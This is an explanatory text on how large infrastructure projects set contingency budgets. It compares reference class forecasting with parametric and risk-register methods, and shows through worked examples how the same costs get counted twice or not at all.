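Flyvbjerg and Budzier cite a water tunnel at Niagara whose risk assessment fell short. In 2004 the electricity company Ontario Power Generation approved a budget of C$985 million for the tunnel, including C$112 million of contingency. A quantified risk assessment had put the contingency for the tunnelling contract at C$96 million, which was supposed to give 90% certainty. The boring machine then advanced about 6 metres a day instead of the planned 14.5, and the tunnel cost C$1.5 billion, an overrun of more than four times the whole contingency.

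A P90 estimate should be exceeded one time in ten, so a single failure proves little, but a miss this large suggests that the assessed ranges were far too narrow. Past outcomes would have given a better forecast, though still too low. The 56 tunnels in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data overran by 38% on average, and adding that to Niagara's base estimate of C$873 million gives about C$1.2 billion.

### Hong Kong's roads

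Since 1993, engineers in Hong Kong's public works departments had priced each project's risks and added the total to the base estimate as contingency. In 2012 the government commissioned a study of whether past projects could supply the figure instead. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, report the results. They collected records for 25 roads that had each cost more than HK$100 million, and measured overruns from base estimates without contingency. The last column applies their uplifts to a road with a base estimate of HK$1 billion:

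| Approval stage | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | Budget at P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category C: accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | HK$1.44 billion |
| Category B: investigation and design | 7% | 34% | HK$1.34 billion |
| Category A: ready for tender | −1% | 14% | HK$1.14 billion |

The uplift replaces the risk register's total. A team whose register came to HK$200 million at Category C would still add HK$440 million to its budget at P80, or HK$130 million at P50.

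British roads had a P50 uplift of 18% at every stage, but Hong Kong's fell to roughly zero by the time roads were ready for tender. At that point, a typical Hong Kong road's base estimate was about right without any contingency. A government that used the British figure would have set aside money that most of these roads did not need.

However, the figures come from very few roads. Forecasting seemed to improve after 1993, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded projects that started earlier, leaving only 18 roads in their test of the Category C uplifts. They removed one road at a time, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the removed road's overrun. The P50 uplift would have been enough for nine of the 18 roads and the P80 uplift for 14, close to the intended 50% and 80%.

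This result confirms the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that the uplifts would suit the next road, because the test could hardly have produced any other result. Removing a road from the lower half of the ranking leaves a median above that road's overrun, and removing one from the upper half leaves a median below its overrun. Any 18 different overruns would therefore give exactly nine successes at P50 and, for similar reasons, 13 or 14 at P80.

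Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found that early estimates tended to be too high once they included the contingencies from the old process. This counts against the argument that risk workshops allow too little, because at least in Hong Kong, some of the bottom-up allowances seem to have been too generous.

### Dams

Flyvbjerg and Budzier measured cost overruns on 274 hydro-electric dam projects against the estimate at the decision to build. The P50 uplift was 34% and the P80 was 104%. A dam with an estimated cost of C$1 billion would therefore need a budget of C$1.34 billion for an even chance of staying within it, and C$2.04 billion for an 80% chance.

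The average overrun was 96%, almost as high as the P80, because a few dams cost many times their estimates. The worst, the Visegrad project of 1980 to 1995, overran by 5,142% and raised the average by about 19 percentage points.

An organisation that budgeted for many dams at the P50 would run short by much more than a client who did the same for roads. For each dam estimated at C$1 billion, it would have C$340 million to cover an average overrun of C$960 million.

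The forecast also depends on which dams are included in the comparison. The 19 Canadian dams overran by 41% on average and the others by 99%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Flyvbjerg and Budzier pooled them. As with the six British bridges and tunnels, a sample of 19 could easily hide a real difference. For a C$1 billion dam in Canada, the choice changes the expected cost from C$1.41 billion to almost C$2 billion.

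### Nuclear waste

Finding close comparisons is harder for a type of project that few countries have finished. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study by Oxford Global Projects, forecasts the cost of Switzerland's planned underground waste stores. The consultants combined 22 waste storage projects with 194 nuclear power stations, for a total of 216. The table compares their uplifts with the plant operators' own contingency, using the operators' base cost of CHF 8.13 billion:

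| Source of the addition | Addition | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' 2016 cost study | 23% | CHF 10.0 billion |
| Past nuclear projects, P50 | 67% | CHF 13.6 billion |
| Past nuclear projects, P80 | 202% | CHF 24.5 billion |

The consultants pooled the projects because they found no significant difference in cost overruns between power stations and waste stores. Median overruns were broadly similar, at 68% for power stations, 40% for high-level waste stores and 73% for stores holding less radioactive waste, so the P50 is reasonably consistent with the waste projects. The P80 is less reliable because it depends on the worst fifth of the group, and nine out of ten projects in the group are power stations.

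An underground waste store also resembles a mine in some ways. The consultants examined 31 underground mines but excluded them because, as a group, they had significantly lower overruns than the nuclear projects. The 20 deepest mines had a median overrun of zero. But the 11 high-level waste stores did not differ significantly from the 11 shallower mines, so the tests alone are not enough to decide whether a waste store should be grouped with mines or with nuclear projects. Including some mines would probably have lowered the uplift.

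Another uncertainty works in the opposite direction. The consultants could not establish how much contingency the past budgets already contained. The operators' 23% would have been enough for 28% of past projects if the budgets contained none, about 17% if they contained 10% (which is common for nuclear decommissioning), and only about 3% if they contained around 20%. If past budgets contained any contingency, the uplifts are also too low.

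### What happens to the risk register

In Flyvbjerg's approach, the risk register no longer determines the size of the allowance, but a project team still needs it to decide who will deal with each risk and which risks are worth preventing. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how Hong Kong and Britain required teams to compare their estimates with past projects at each approval stage, so that officials could question a low total.

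The register can also provide the hard evidence that Flyvbjerg and Budzier require before a team raises or lowers the uplift. They expect the gap between a risk assessment and a reference class forecast to narrow as planning continues, but never to close.

Australian rules allow a similar division of labour. The Commonwealth of Australia lists reference class forecasting among its methods for setting the contingency on smaller transport projects, and it expects a risk assessment for every project. It rejects generic percentage ranges, which come from projects too different from the new one.

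The drawback is that when the register doesn't affect the budget, a team has less reason to spend time filling it in carefully.

### Treating underestimation as a risk

In *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets*, John Hollmann, a cost engineer who has written much of AACE International's guidance on contingency, also starts from a record of large overruns. He reports that large projects in the chemical process industries exceed their approved budgets by 21% on average, even though those budgets include contingency. The projects typically needed a contingency of about 31% but had only 5% to 10%.

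Small projects, however, tend to finish under budget. An engineer at a plant may manage many of them and can't spend weeks asking for more money each time, so she puts a cushion in every estimate. A standard uplift would make these estimates worse. Hollmann argues that underestimation varies with the project and the organisation behind it, and that these differences can be measured before the money is approved.

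AACE International calls such causes systemic risks. Much of the evidence that these risks can be measured goes back to *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used confidential records from 34 companies to compare estimates made at several stages with what 44 North American process plants eventually cost. Most of the variation in cost growth depended on how new the technology was, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Unexpected inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes were not the main causes of underestimation.

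These findings support part of Flyvbjerg's argument, since they also suggest that the main cause of cost growth arises before construction. But they undermine the idea that every project in a class should start with the same uplift. If cost growth varies with features that a company can observe early, the forecast should take those features into account.

Hollmann does this with a parametric model, an equation that converts ratings of the project into a percentage:

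Systemic contingency (%) = constant + (a × scope definition) + (b × complexity) + (c × estimate bias) + other terms

Analysts find the constant and the coefficients by regression, choosing the values that best reproduce the cost growth of past projects. One term covers new technology. Another, the bias rating, accounts for optimism, and a reviewer can check it by comparing the estimate with past performance. If installing a given quantity of pipe took between 10 and 18 hours on earlier jobs, an estimate of 10 hours is aggressive and needs more contingency than an estimate of 14.

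The team then adds the expected value of its most important specific risks:

Total contingency = (systemic percentage × base estimate) + sum of (probability × cost) for each major risk

AACE International's *Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination Using Expected Value* (2021) generally recommends using a parametric model for systemic risks and expected values for specific ones.

### A road in Hollmann's model

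The Commonwealth of Australia applies Hollmann's coefficients to a hypothetical road with a simple design and few connections to other projects:

| Input | Rating | Coefficient | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −30.5 |
| Scope definition | 3 | 9.8 | +29.4 |
| New technology | 0% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.2 | +2.4 |
| Adjustment for having no major equipment | | | +4 |
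| Adjustment for 40% of work at a fixed price | | | −3 |
| Typical estimate bias | | | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.3, rounded to 2 |

The average systemic contingency is 2% of the base estimate, with a P10 of −5% and a P90 of 9%. For a A$10 million base estimate, the average contingency would be A$200,000. "Typical" bias adds nothing to the contingency because the model already includes an ordinary amount of optimism.

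The scope rating affects the allowance far more than any other factor. A higher rating means the scope is less completely defined, so a road rated 4 instead of 3 would need an allowance of 12%, or A$1.2 million, and a road rated 5 would need 22%.

The next step is to add the specific risks. In the Commonwealth's example, an extreme storm or flood has a 25% chance of happening and would most likely cost A$250,000, which gives an expected value of A$62,500. If the storm or flood were the only major risk on the A$10 million road, the total contingency would be A$262,500.

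The Commonwealth's own version has seven specific risks and uses a simulation to combine them with the systemic percentage. The hypothetical project costs A$11.6 million on average and A$12.6 million at P90. The possibility that the road will need extra noise walls has the largest influence on the total, followed by systemic risk.

The simulation probably understates the project's uncertainty. The parametric model gives one chance in ten of a systemic cost above 9%, but the simulation uses 9% as the highest possible value and −5% as the lowest. Under the triangular distribution the Commonwealth applies, this lowers the P90 for systemic risk from 9% to about 5.7%. Anyone copying the example can avoid this by entering the two figures as percentiles.

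### Keeping the two parts separate

The systemic percentage comes from the total cost growth of past projects, which already includes ordinary storms, late deliveries and small design errors. Pricing these separately would count them twice. Hollmann therefore tells teams never to price the whole register, which may hold hundreds of entries, and expects fewer than ten major risks on a well-managed project. The Commonwealth allows up to 20. It drops any risk that would change the total by less than 0.5% at an early stage, or by less than 0.2% in a detailed estimate.

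For the earliest estimates, Hollmann uses only the systemic percentage, because nobody yet knows enough to price specific events. His method then resembles Flyvbjerg's, since the whole allowance comes from past outcomes. The main difference is that Hollmann's percentage varies with the project's ratings.

Removing the small risks reduces the overlap but may not eliminate it, because past projects had large problems too. As with the Treasury's formula, the separation works best for risks that were rare on past projects, and a rule based only on size does not account for how rare a risk was.

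### Data, project knowledge and what a manager can do

A reference class needs only the estimated and final costs of past projects. Even these can be hard to find, and retrieving and checking the records took much of the effort in Hong Kong. A parametric model also needs ratings of how well defined and how complex each project was at the time of the estimate. Few organisations keep such ratings, and Hollmann acknowledges that most companies can't build an equation from their own history.

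AACE International's *Cost Estimate Accuracy Range and Contingency Determination* uses the RAND model to produce tables of contingency percentages, so a company can look up a figure without doing its own regression. But the RAND model is based on process plants built before 1981, and the version applied to the Australian road still has an input for the severity of a chemical process. The Commonwealth stresses that agencies need to test the percentages against their own projects. An average of 2% for systemic risk looks low next to the 20% mean uplift for British roads at the full business case, although the British figure also covers specific risks.

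The parametric model uses more of what the team knows than a single reference class does. Suppose two roads each have a base estimate of A$100 million, but one has a scope rating of 3 and the other a rating of 5. The reference class gives both the same allowance. If the other inputs are the same for both roads, Hollmann's coefficients give allowances of A$2 million and A$22 million respectively. If the ratings are accurate, these separate figures are much more useful to someone choosing between the roads.

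However, the accuracy of the ratings is a serious weakness. Hollmann observes that few projects reach the level of definition their teams aim for before funding, and most are closer to the next level down. In the road example, a team that gave itself a 3 when it deserved a 4 would cut its systemic contingency from 12% to 2%. HS2 Ltd had the same problem when it scored its own progress on the causes of overruns. Hollmann prefers independent reviewers to check estimates, and the scope rating needs independent review at least as much.

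Hollmann's main complaint about reference class forecasting is that it amounts to accepting risk. Learning that similar dams needed another 104% at P80 does not tell a manager what to change, whereas a manager who learns that poor scope definition accounts for most of the contingency can pay for more design work. The criticism fairly describes the uplift but is less fair to Flyvbjerg, who also recommends independent reviews, incentives for accurate forecasts and designs made of repeated modules.

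Better definition may save less than the equation implies. A lower percentage may only mean that the designers have moved the cost of forgotten work into the base estimate, as with the British uplifts that fall from one business case to the next. The project's cost would then be more predictable but no lower, which is still valuable before anyone commits to building.

### Using each method to check the other

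*Managing Cost Risk & Uncertainty In Infrastructure Projects* (Infrastructure Risk Group, 2013) recommends that leading organisations stop using standard optimism-bias uplifts for early estimates. It recommends that they instead calculate the allowance from an analysis of the project's own risks and check it against a reference class. The group was made up of risk managers from British infrastructure organisations, including Crossrail, Heathrow and London Underground.

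The group objected to standard uplifts partly because they could turn into budgets. Officials might add 44% to a road estimate to test its value for money, and the project team would later receive the 44% as contingency and spend it whether they needed it or not. A general percentage also gave teams little reason to find out which risks they faced. If the allowance were calculated from specific risks, teams could see that preventing one reduced the money required.

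The evidence is mixed on whether managers spend contingency just because it is available. Half of the Hong Kong roads finished below their Category C budgets, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of such spending. They thought this was unusual and might reflect local management culture, so the finding does not disprove the British group's concern.

Two members of the Infrastructure Risk Group had already moved away from standard uplifts. The Highways Agency, then responsible for England's main roads, appraised projects using only specific risk analyses. Network Rail started with a general uplift, then moved to reference class forecasting and later to an analysis of each project's risks. The group also wanted estimators to develop the base cost and the risk allowance together, ideally in one model, so that they could see when both included money for the same problem.

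This gives the register a larger role than Flyvbjerg's approach does, where past projects set the sum and the register helps to explain it. Starting from the register, as the Infrastructure Risk Group recommends, suits an organisation with good risk data and a record of accurate assessments. Without that record, starting from past projects is safer, because a team that already has a figure from its register can easily dismiss a reference class that produces an unwelcome one. The group's recommendation does not specify how large a gap between the two figures should make a team revise its own.

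## How the same cost gets counted twice, or not at all

Anyone who adds a risk allowance to an uplift has to know which costs each one covers. The budget will be too high if both include the cost of poor ground conditions, for example, and too low if neither does because the people who set each figure assumed the other included it. Which costs each one covers depends mostly on the overrun baseline, the earlier estimate against which analysts measured past overruns.

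### The algebra of the baseline

Let B be a new road's base estimate, R the expected value of its identified risks, and u the average past overrun as a fraction of the estimate. Past roads cost, on average, (1 + u) times their estimates, so the estimator has to apply u to the same kind of estimate for the new road. That is B if the past estimates left out identified risks, or B + R if they included them.

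If analysts measured the overruns from base estimates that held no money for risk:

Expected cost = B × (1 + u)

If they measured them from budgets that already included an allowance like R:

Expected cost = (B + R) × (1 + u)

With B = £100 million, R = £15 million and u = 30%, the results are:

| Overrun baseline | Expected cost | If the estimator uplifts the base alone | If the estimator uplifts base plus risks |
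|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimates | £130 million | Correct | £149.5 million, £19.5 million too high |
| Budgets with a similar allowance | £149.5 million | £130 million, £19.5 million too low | Correct |

The error is R × (1 + u), which is the £15 million allowance plus 30% of it. An estimator who uplifts the base and then adds the £15 million unchanged gets £145 million, which is wrong on either baseline. Appraisers who follow the Treasury's contingency formula can make the same mistake when they add the cost of a risk they haven't prevented to a full uplift.

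The two rows describe different histories. A 30% overrun on base estimates means that past roads cost 30% more than their base. A 30% overrun on budgets with a 15% allowance means that they cost 49.5% more. Analysts who know both earlier figures can convert one overrun into the other:

1 + overrun on base = (1 + past allowance as a share of base) × (1 + overrun on budget)

If past roads cost 30% more than their base estimates and their budgets included a 15% allowance, they overran those budgets by 13%. Adding 30% to a £100 million base estimate or 13% to a £115 million budget gives the same £130 million. An uplift percentage is therefore of little use without a description of the estimate it came from.

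The size of the old allowance matters too. Suppose past road budgets included a flat 10% for risk and still overran by 30%. Those roads cost 1.10 × 1.30 = 1.43 times their base estimates, so a similar new road with a base estimate of £100 million should cost £143 million. Adding 30% to the full £115 million would give £149.5 million, because the new register includes some costs that the old budgets left to become overruns. The higher figure would be justified only if the register is longer because the road is riskier, not because the team looked harder for risks.

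### Which baseline the British studies used

The three studies behind the British uplifts had different baselines, and only the latest is clear about risk money:

| Study | Stage of the earlier estimate | Did it include money for risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Mott MacDonald, 2002 | Mostly strategic outline or outline case | Unknown for some projects |
| Flyvbjerg, 2004 | Decision to build, or tender if that was missing | Unknown |
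| Department for Transport, 2020 | Each of the three business cases | No |

Business cases in the 2002 study often added a contingency to the capital estimate, and Mott MacDonald could not always tell whether the figures included one. Its glossary excludes inflation, optimism bias and the cost of managing risks from the estimate that appraisers should uplift, but doesn't mention contingency. For an ordinary road with a base estimate of £100 million, the 44% uplift gives £144 million if the past estimates held no contingency. If they all held 10%, the uplift applies to £110 million and gives £158.4 million.

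Flyvbjerg told planners to apply the 2004 uplifts "on top of a standard budget including standard contingencies". The Department for Transport had told him that British highway budgets used to include a 10% contingency. On that assumption, a road with a £100 million base has a standard budget of £110 million, and the 15% uplift brings its P50 to £126.5 million. Applying the 15% to the base alone gives £115 million. Flyvbjerg also warned against including more contingency in the new budget than the old ones had, so a team with £15 million of priced risks would still start from £110 million.

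Arup's review of the Edinburgh tram did not follow that instruction, because it applied the rail uplifts to the bare £255 million base. If past rail budgets had also included a 10% allowance, the P50 should have been about £393 million instead of £357 million, and the P80 about £440 million instead of £400 million. The 10% figure comes from roads, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

The Department for Transport's 2020 uplifts describe overruns on base estimates, so the right formula for them is B × (1 + u), which has been the department's rule since 2021.

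The 2020 uplifts may be somewhat too low for a base estimate without contingency, because some contingency may remain in the data behind them. Oxford Global Projects said that it had removed contingency from the past estimates, but did not explain how it did this for Flyvbjerg's older data, where he had been unable to identify it. If every road budget in the 2004 data had added 10% for contingency, removing it would have raised the median overrun from 15% to 26.5%. The 2020 median for British roads is only 18%. The two samples differ, and the older budgets may have held little contingency, but contingency left in the data could also explain the low figure.

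### Margins inside rates and bids

Estimators can also put risk money into the base estimate. The Infrastructure Risk Group describes teams that hide contingency in base costs because the official contingency is too small or takes too long to release. The same risk may then appear again in the risk allowance.

Suppose a road needs 500,000 cubic metres of excavation at an expected £20 per cubic metre, or £10 million. The estimator is worried about rock and uses £22, which adds £1 million. The risk register holds another £1 million for rock. If past roads overran their unpadded base estimates by 30%, the excavation should cost £13 million, which already includes the usual trouble with rock. The team instead adds 30% to its padded £11 million estimate, then adds the £1 million from the register, for a budget of £15.3 million.

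The higher rate is harmless if earlier estimators padded their rates in the same way. Their padding made the recorded overruns smaller, so the uplift should be applied to a padded estimate, and removing the padding would make the forecast too low. A reviewer should compare the new rates with those in past *estimates* as well as with the prices contractors charged. Flyvbjerg suggests a similar comparison for whole projects. A road may need a smaller uplift if its estimated cost per mile is higher than that of earlier roads because the team has allowed for more risk.

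A contractor who accepts a risk will normally charge for it. Suppose a contractor takes on the risk of bad ground, which has an expected cost of £4 million, and raises a £100 million bid to £105 million. If the client also keeps £4 million for this risk in its own risk register, the budget becomes £109 million. A standard uplift may then count the same risk a third time. According to Mott MacDonald, the public sector has traditionally kept this risk on civil engineering projects, so their overruns include the cost of bad ground.

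The opposite mistake is to delete the risk from the client's register because the contract transfers it, without checking whether the contractor has priced it. Both Mott MacDonald and the Infrastructure Risk Group describe contractors who bid low to win the work and then try to recover the money through claims. If one firm bids £100 million when others have bid £105 million on the same terms, it may be more efficient, or it may have left out the ground risk. A client who accepts the low bid and sets nothing aside for disputes may have no money for bad ground.

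Two public bodies can also each set aside money for the same risk. Suppose a railway company and a metro operator are building side by side, and there is a 30% chance that a shared wall will need £10 million of repairs. If each holds £3 million, the public sector has set aside £6 million for an expected bill of £3 million. If damage to the wall would instead cost *each* of them £10 million, each needs its own £3 million. The Infrastructure Risk Group found only one successful case of neighbouring programmes managing such risks together, in which a dedicated team worked across Crossrail and London Underground.

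### Work that clients add or cut

An uplift usually covers some changes of scope, so it can overlap with a client's reserve for them. Suppose past roads overran by 30% on average, and added work accounted for 10 percentage points of this. A £130 million budget for a £100 million road then includes £10 million for added work. If the client also holds a £10 million management reserve for the same purpose, it has budgeted for that work twice. It could keep the reserve and lower the uplift to 20%. But if the analysts had already removed added work from the data, the uplift would already be 20%, and a client without a reserve would have no money for added work.

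Few clients can make this split. Flyvbjerg considered scope change an important cause of overruns but had too little data to divide the average overrun among its causes. Mott MacDonald's largest category, the inadequate business case, combines poorly stated requirements with poorly defined scope. It can therefore include both a junction that ministers asked for later, which belongs in a reserve for added work, and drainage that the designers forgot, which does not.

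Cuts in scope have the opposite effect on the data. Suppose a client approves a railway at £300 million, sees costs rising, drops a station that would have cost £60 million, and finishes at £300 million. The records show no overrun, although the railway as approved would have cost £360 million, 20% more than its estimate. An uplift based on many such projects would be too low for a client who intends to build everything in the plan. The rail overruns in the 2004 data fell into two clusters, and Flyvbjerg considered whether scope cuts explained the lower one. He thought chance was more likely, since there were only 46 projects, but he could not tell from the data.

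### Inflation

Suppose engineers estimated a past road at £100 million in that year's prices, the client eventually paid £125 million, and prices rose by 15% in between. In the original prices the road cost £108.7 million, so the real overrun was 8.7%. An analyst who compares the two cash figures gets an overrun of 25%. If the analyst applies that 25% to an identical new road and then adds 15% for future inflation, the forecast is £143.75 million for a road that should cost £125 million.

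Planners can also leave out unexpected inflation. An uplift based on real overruns doesn't cover errors in a cash budget's inflation forecast. Across 116 British projects in the Department for Transport's 2020 study, the median gap between the cash overrun and the real overrun was 4 percentage points. In the study's example, a railway has a base estimate of £250 million, including forecast inflation. The 19% P50 uplift adds £47.5 million, and a further 4% for unexpected inflation adds £10 million, for a total of £307.5 million. If the uplift came from cash overruns, it would already include unexpected inflation, and adding the £10 million would count it twice.

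Even two overruns stated in real terms may not be comparable. Mott MacDonald adjusted for changes in tender prices and construction costs, while Oxford Global Projects removed only general inflation. Between 1993 and 2018, British civil engineering costs rose by 4.0% a year and general prices by 1.9%. Over five years, that difference would add about 11% to a road's cost after adjusting for general inflation, even if the engineers had estimated every quantity correctly.

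If past estimators did not allow for this difference, it became part of the overruns. A promoter who adds it to a new base estimate and then applies the uplift counts it twice. The £24.60 million road in the department's 2024 example includes about £1 million of this extra inflation in its base estimate, so some overlap is possible. The overlap is probably small for recent projects, because civil engineering costs rose only 0.4 percentage points a year faster than general prices from 2008 to 2018.

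### Ranges that repeat the risk register

In a simulation, a range on a base cost and a separate risk event can cover the same problem. The Commonwealth of Australia lists common risk register entries that a range often already covers. Unexpected rock affects the earthworks rate, soft ground under bored piles affects the quantity of piling, and wet weather affects the duration of the work.

The Commonwealth models a hypothetical A$80 million project twice to show that the two approaches are alternatives. One version has ten separate risks. The other has a single range for the whole project, from 5% to 20% above the base cost, with 10% most likely. The resulting curves are broadly similar, and each approach adds roughly A$10 million on average. A team that put both the ten risks and the range into one model would forecast about A$100 million instead of A$90 million.

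A risk can also be left out of both the estimate ranges and the risk register. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rock that would cost £10 million to remove. The estimator narrows the earthworks range because rock is in the register, and the risk manager deletes rock from the register because earthworks has a range. The budget then omits £4 million of expected cost, and neither document looks wrong when read alone. Teams can prevent this by writing the causes next to each range. The Commonwealth advises against ranges without a stated cause because they don't explain why a cost might vary. A reviewer also can't check such ranges against the register.

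### Two P80s in one budget

Cautious promoters sometimes add a safety margin to a figure that already has one. Suppose a British road at full business case has a base estimate of £100 million and a P80 risk allowance of £20 million from its risk simulation, and the P80 uplift for that stage is 37%. A promoter who applies the uplift to the base estimate plus the allowance gets £120 million × 1.37, or £164.4 million. But the 37% is based on past overruns against base estimates, so £137 million already has an 80% chance of being enough if the road resembles past ones.

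Even when an uplift is meant to apply to base plus risks, the promoter could still use the wrong risk allowance. If the past budgets included risks at their expected values, the matching budget for the new road is £115 million, and a 37% uplift brings it to £157.6 million. Using the P80 allowance instead adds another £6.9 million, which the past record doesn't justify.

Adding two P80 margins together usually sets aside more than a P80 budget needs, even if the margins cover entirely different costs. For two independent costs with equally wide, bell-shaped distributions, the sum of the P80s has about an 88% chance of covering both. In the high case for the £250 million railway in the Department for Transport's 2020 study, Oxford Global Projects adds £150 million for the P80 cost overrun and £25 million for the P80 inflation error, which makes £425 million. That budget probably has more than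 an 80% chance of being enough, unless cost overruns and inflation errors tend to be high together.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can look for these errors in the following order:

1. Find out where the uplift came from, what stage the past estimates had reached, and whether they included money for risk. If nobody knows, calculate both B × (1 + u) and (B + R) × (1 + u) and give decision-makers the range.
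2. Put the new estimate on the same footing as the past ones before applying the uplift. It should be at the same stage and have the same kind of risk allowance, or none.
3. Compare the unit rates with those in earlier estimates, and ask bidders which risks their prices include.
4. Take the five largest risks and search for each one in the rates, ranges, bids, register and uplift, and in the budgets of neighbouring projects. Remove duplicates, and add money for any risk that appears nowhere.
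5. Ask who will pay for work that the client adds later, and whether the uplift already covers it.
6. Check that the estimate and the past overruns treat inflation in the same way, then add future inflation once.
7. Make sure that the total has only one margin for safety.
8. Work out how far the total is above the base estimate, and count how many past projects went higher.

Suppose a promoter seeks final approval for a British road with a base estimate of £104 million in today's prices. The promoter adds a P80 risk allowance of £20 million, applies the 37% uplift to both, and then includes a £5 million reserve for added work, for a total of £174.9 million. The reviewer finds that the rates contain £4 million of padding that earlier estimates did not have. The client wants a cash budget with an 80% chance of being enough, and expects prices to rise by 8%.

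| Correction | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Budget as submitted | | £174.9 million |
| Apply the uplift to the base alone | −£27.4 million | £147.5 million |
| Remove the padding and the uplift on it | −£5.5 million | £142.0 million |
| Remove the reserve, which the uplift already covers | −£5.0 million | £137.0 million |
| Add expected inflation | +£11.0 million | £148.0 million |

A reviewer who looked only for double counting would have stopped at £137 million and left the client £11 million short.

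## Whether risk assessments already capture the usual overrun

When an estimate already includes a risk allowance, a reviewer may not know how large an uplift to add, even with the right baseline. If similar projects finished, on average, at their base estimate plus their assessed risks, the right uplift on that total is zero. Comparing old risk assessments with final costs would show how much uplift is needed, but most published comparisons cover few projects.

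An assessment can also be right on average but understate the spread of possible costs. A team whose estimates are correct on average over many projects may still report P80 figures that nearly half of those projects exceed.

### Forecasts compared with final costs

The most favourable results for risk assessment come from Sydney. In *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating*, Napier and Liu (2008) examined 11 water projects costing between A$4 million and A$120 million. One team had estimated the cost of all 11, using risk workshops and Monte Carlo simulation. Six were alliances, in which the client and contractors share the risk of an overrun and usually set the target cost at P50. The alliances' final costs averaged 0.3% above target, and the worst was 4% above. The other five projects had budgets at or slightly above their P90, and all finished within them,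 as most projects with such generous budgets should.

P10 and P90 figures were available for ten of the projects. Nine finished between the two, and an accurate simulation would put about eight there. This is a good result, but ten projects are too few to prove much. If the ranges contained only 70% of outcomes in the long run, nine or more projects out of ten would still finish within them about 15% of the time.

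The adjustments to the data are a bigger problem. Napier and Liu left out projects with many large scope changes, and subtracted from the final costs any extra cost caused by a risk missing from the model. These adjustments are reasonable for testing how well a team prices the risks on its list, but they remove much of what an uplift is supposed to cover. If a project forecast to cost A$50 million came in at A$60 million because of a risk nobody had listed, the adjusted figures would show a perfect forecast.

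Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, compared the same 11 projects with two other groups. One was roads built by an Australian state authority, whose manual sets the contingency on a detailed estimate at 10% to 20%, based on past results. The other was projects from a survey of project managers at construction companies, who had probably added a conventional fixed percentage for contingency.

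| Source of the contingency | Projects | Average final cost against estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range based on past roads | 36 | 9.7% under | 14.5% |
| Conventional percentage | 38 | 3.9% over | 10.1% |
| Risk assessment (Sydney water projects) | 11 | 3.5% under | 6.0% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that risk assessment could be the most accurate of the three methods. However, the water projects benefited from the earlier adjustments, and the groups differ in many ways besides their estimating method. Only 41 of the 200 project managers replied to the survey, and they reported their own results.

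The road figures show that an allowance based on past projects can be too large. If a typical road's estimate included a 15% contingency, finishing 9.7% under that estimate means the road cost only about 4% more than its base. The authority would have held nearly four times the contingency it needed on average.

Other comparisons favour forecasts based on past projects. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference classes with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which forecasts the final cost from progress and spending so far. Reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found a similar result for 420 Turkish building projects, where reference classes were most accurate in the early stages,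 when a risk workshop has little information to use.

In its 2020 review of such studies, the Department for Transport noted that reference classes outperform other methods only when the past projects are similar to the new one, numerous enough and large enough. It expected forecasts to be most accurate when reference classes were combined with bottom-up estimates. The department also cited two studies, of nine and ten British offshore wind farms, in which reference class forecasting raised the chance of finishing on budget. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because any increase in a budget makes a project more likely to stay within it.

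### Results published since 2024

More recent studies cover more projects. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, compared final costs with late estimates for 276 Swedish transport projects finished between 2004 and 2022:

| Estimate | Average overrun | Median overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last national plan before the go-ahead | 11% | 4% | 36% |
| Government's go-ahead decision | 4% | 1% | 22% |

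These results cover all the projects finished in the period, so they aren't skewed by managers withholding records of their worst ones. They don't separate the base cost from the risk allowance, so they can't show how well Swedish teams assessed risks. But they show that a country's late-stage estimates can be nearly right on average. Adding the 20% mean uplift for British roads to the Swedish go-ahead estimates would have provided far too much money. The standard deviation was 22%, though, so many individual projects still needed protection against overruns.

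English local schemes had similar results. The Department for Transport's *Local Authority Major Schemes* (2026) covers 36 road, tram, bus and mixed schemes approved between 2008 and 2020. Among the 28 that reported their costs, the average overrun was 3%. Fifteen of the 28 went over their forecasts, and larger schemes tended to overrun by more.

The meaning of the 3% depends on what the forecasts included. If they included a risk allowance but no uplift, the allowance captured nearly all of the usual overrun. If they included both, the two together were slightly too small. The average could also change if costs were available for the eight schemes that reported none.

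Larger English road projects have done worse. *Overspending on major projects*, by the campaign group Transport Action Network, cites a 2024 estimate by the roads regulator that the forecast cost of national road improvements had risen by £6.3 billion, or 27%, to £29.9 billion. More than a third of the increase came from one project, the Lower Thames Crossing. The 27% is not comparable with the 3%, because it is based on forecasts rather than final costs and the regulator blamed part of the rise on unexpectedly high inflation. But it suggests that good results on local schemes are a poor guide to how well a major tunnel will keep to its budget.

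### The Edinburgh tram

Edinburgh's tram promoters used the same general method as the Sydney estimators, with a very different result. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, traced how the provision for risk changed as the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, approached construction:

| Date | Estimated cost | Provision included |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484 million | 24% for risk and optimism together |
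| 2006 | £500 million | 12% for risk at P90, no uplift |
| 2007 | £498 million | 15% for risk at P90, no uplift |
| 2008, end of contract negotiations | £512 million | £31.2 million for risk, no uplift |

The 24% uplift resulted from two favourable judgements. The promoters classed the tram as standard civil engineering, where the Treasury's uplift started at 44%, instead of non-standard, where it started at 66%. They then reduced the 44% to 24% because they had made progress in managing 237 identified risks, although nobody could know before construction whether this work would succeed.

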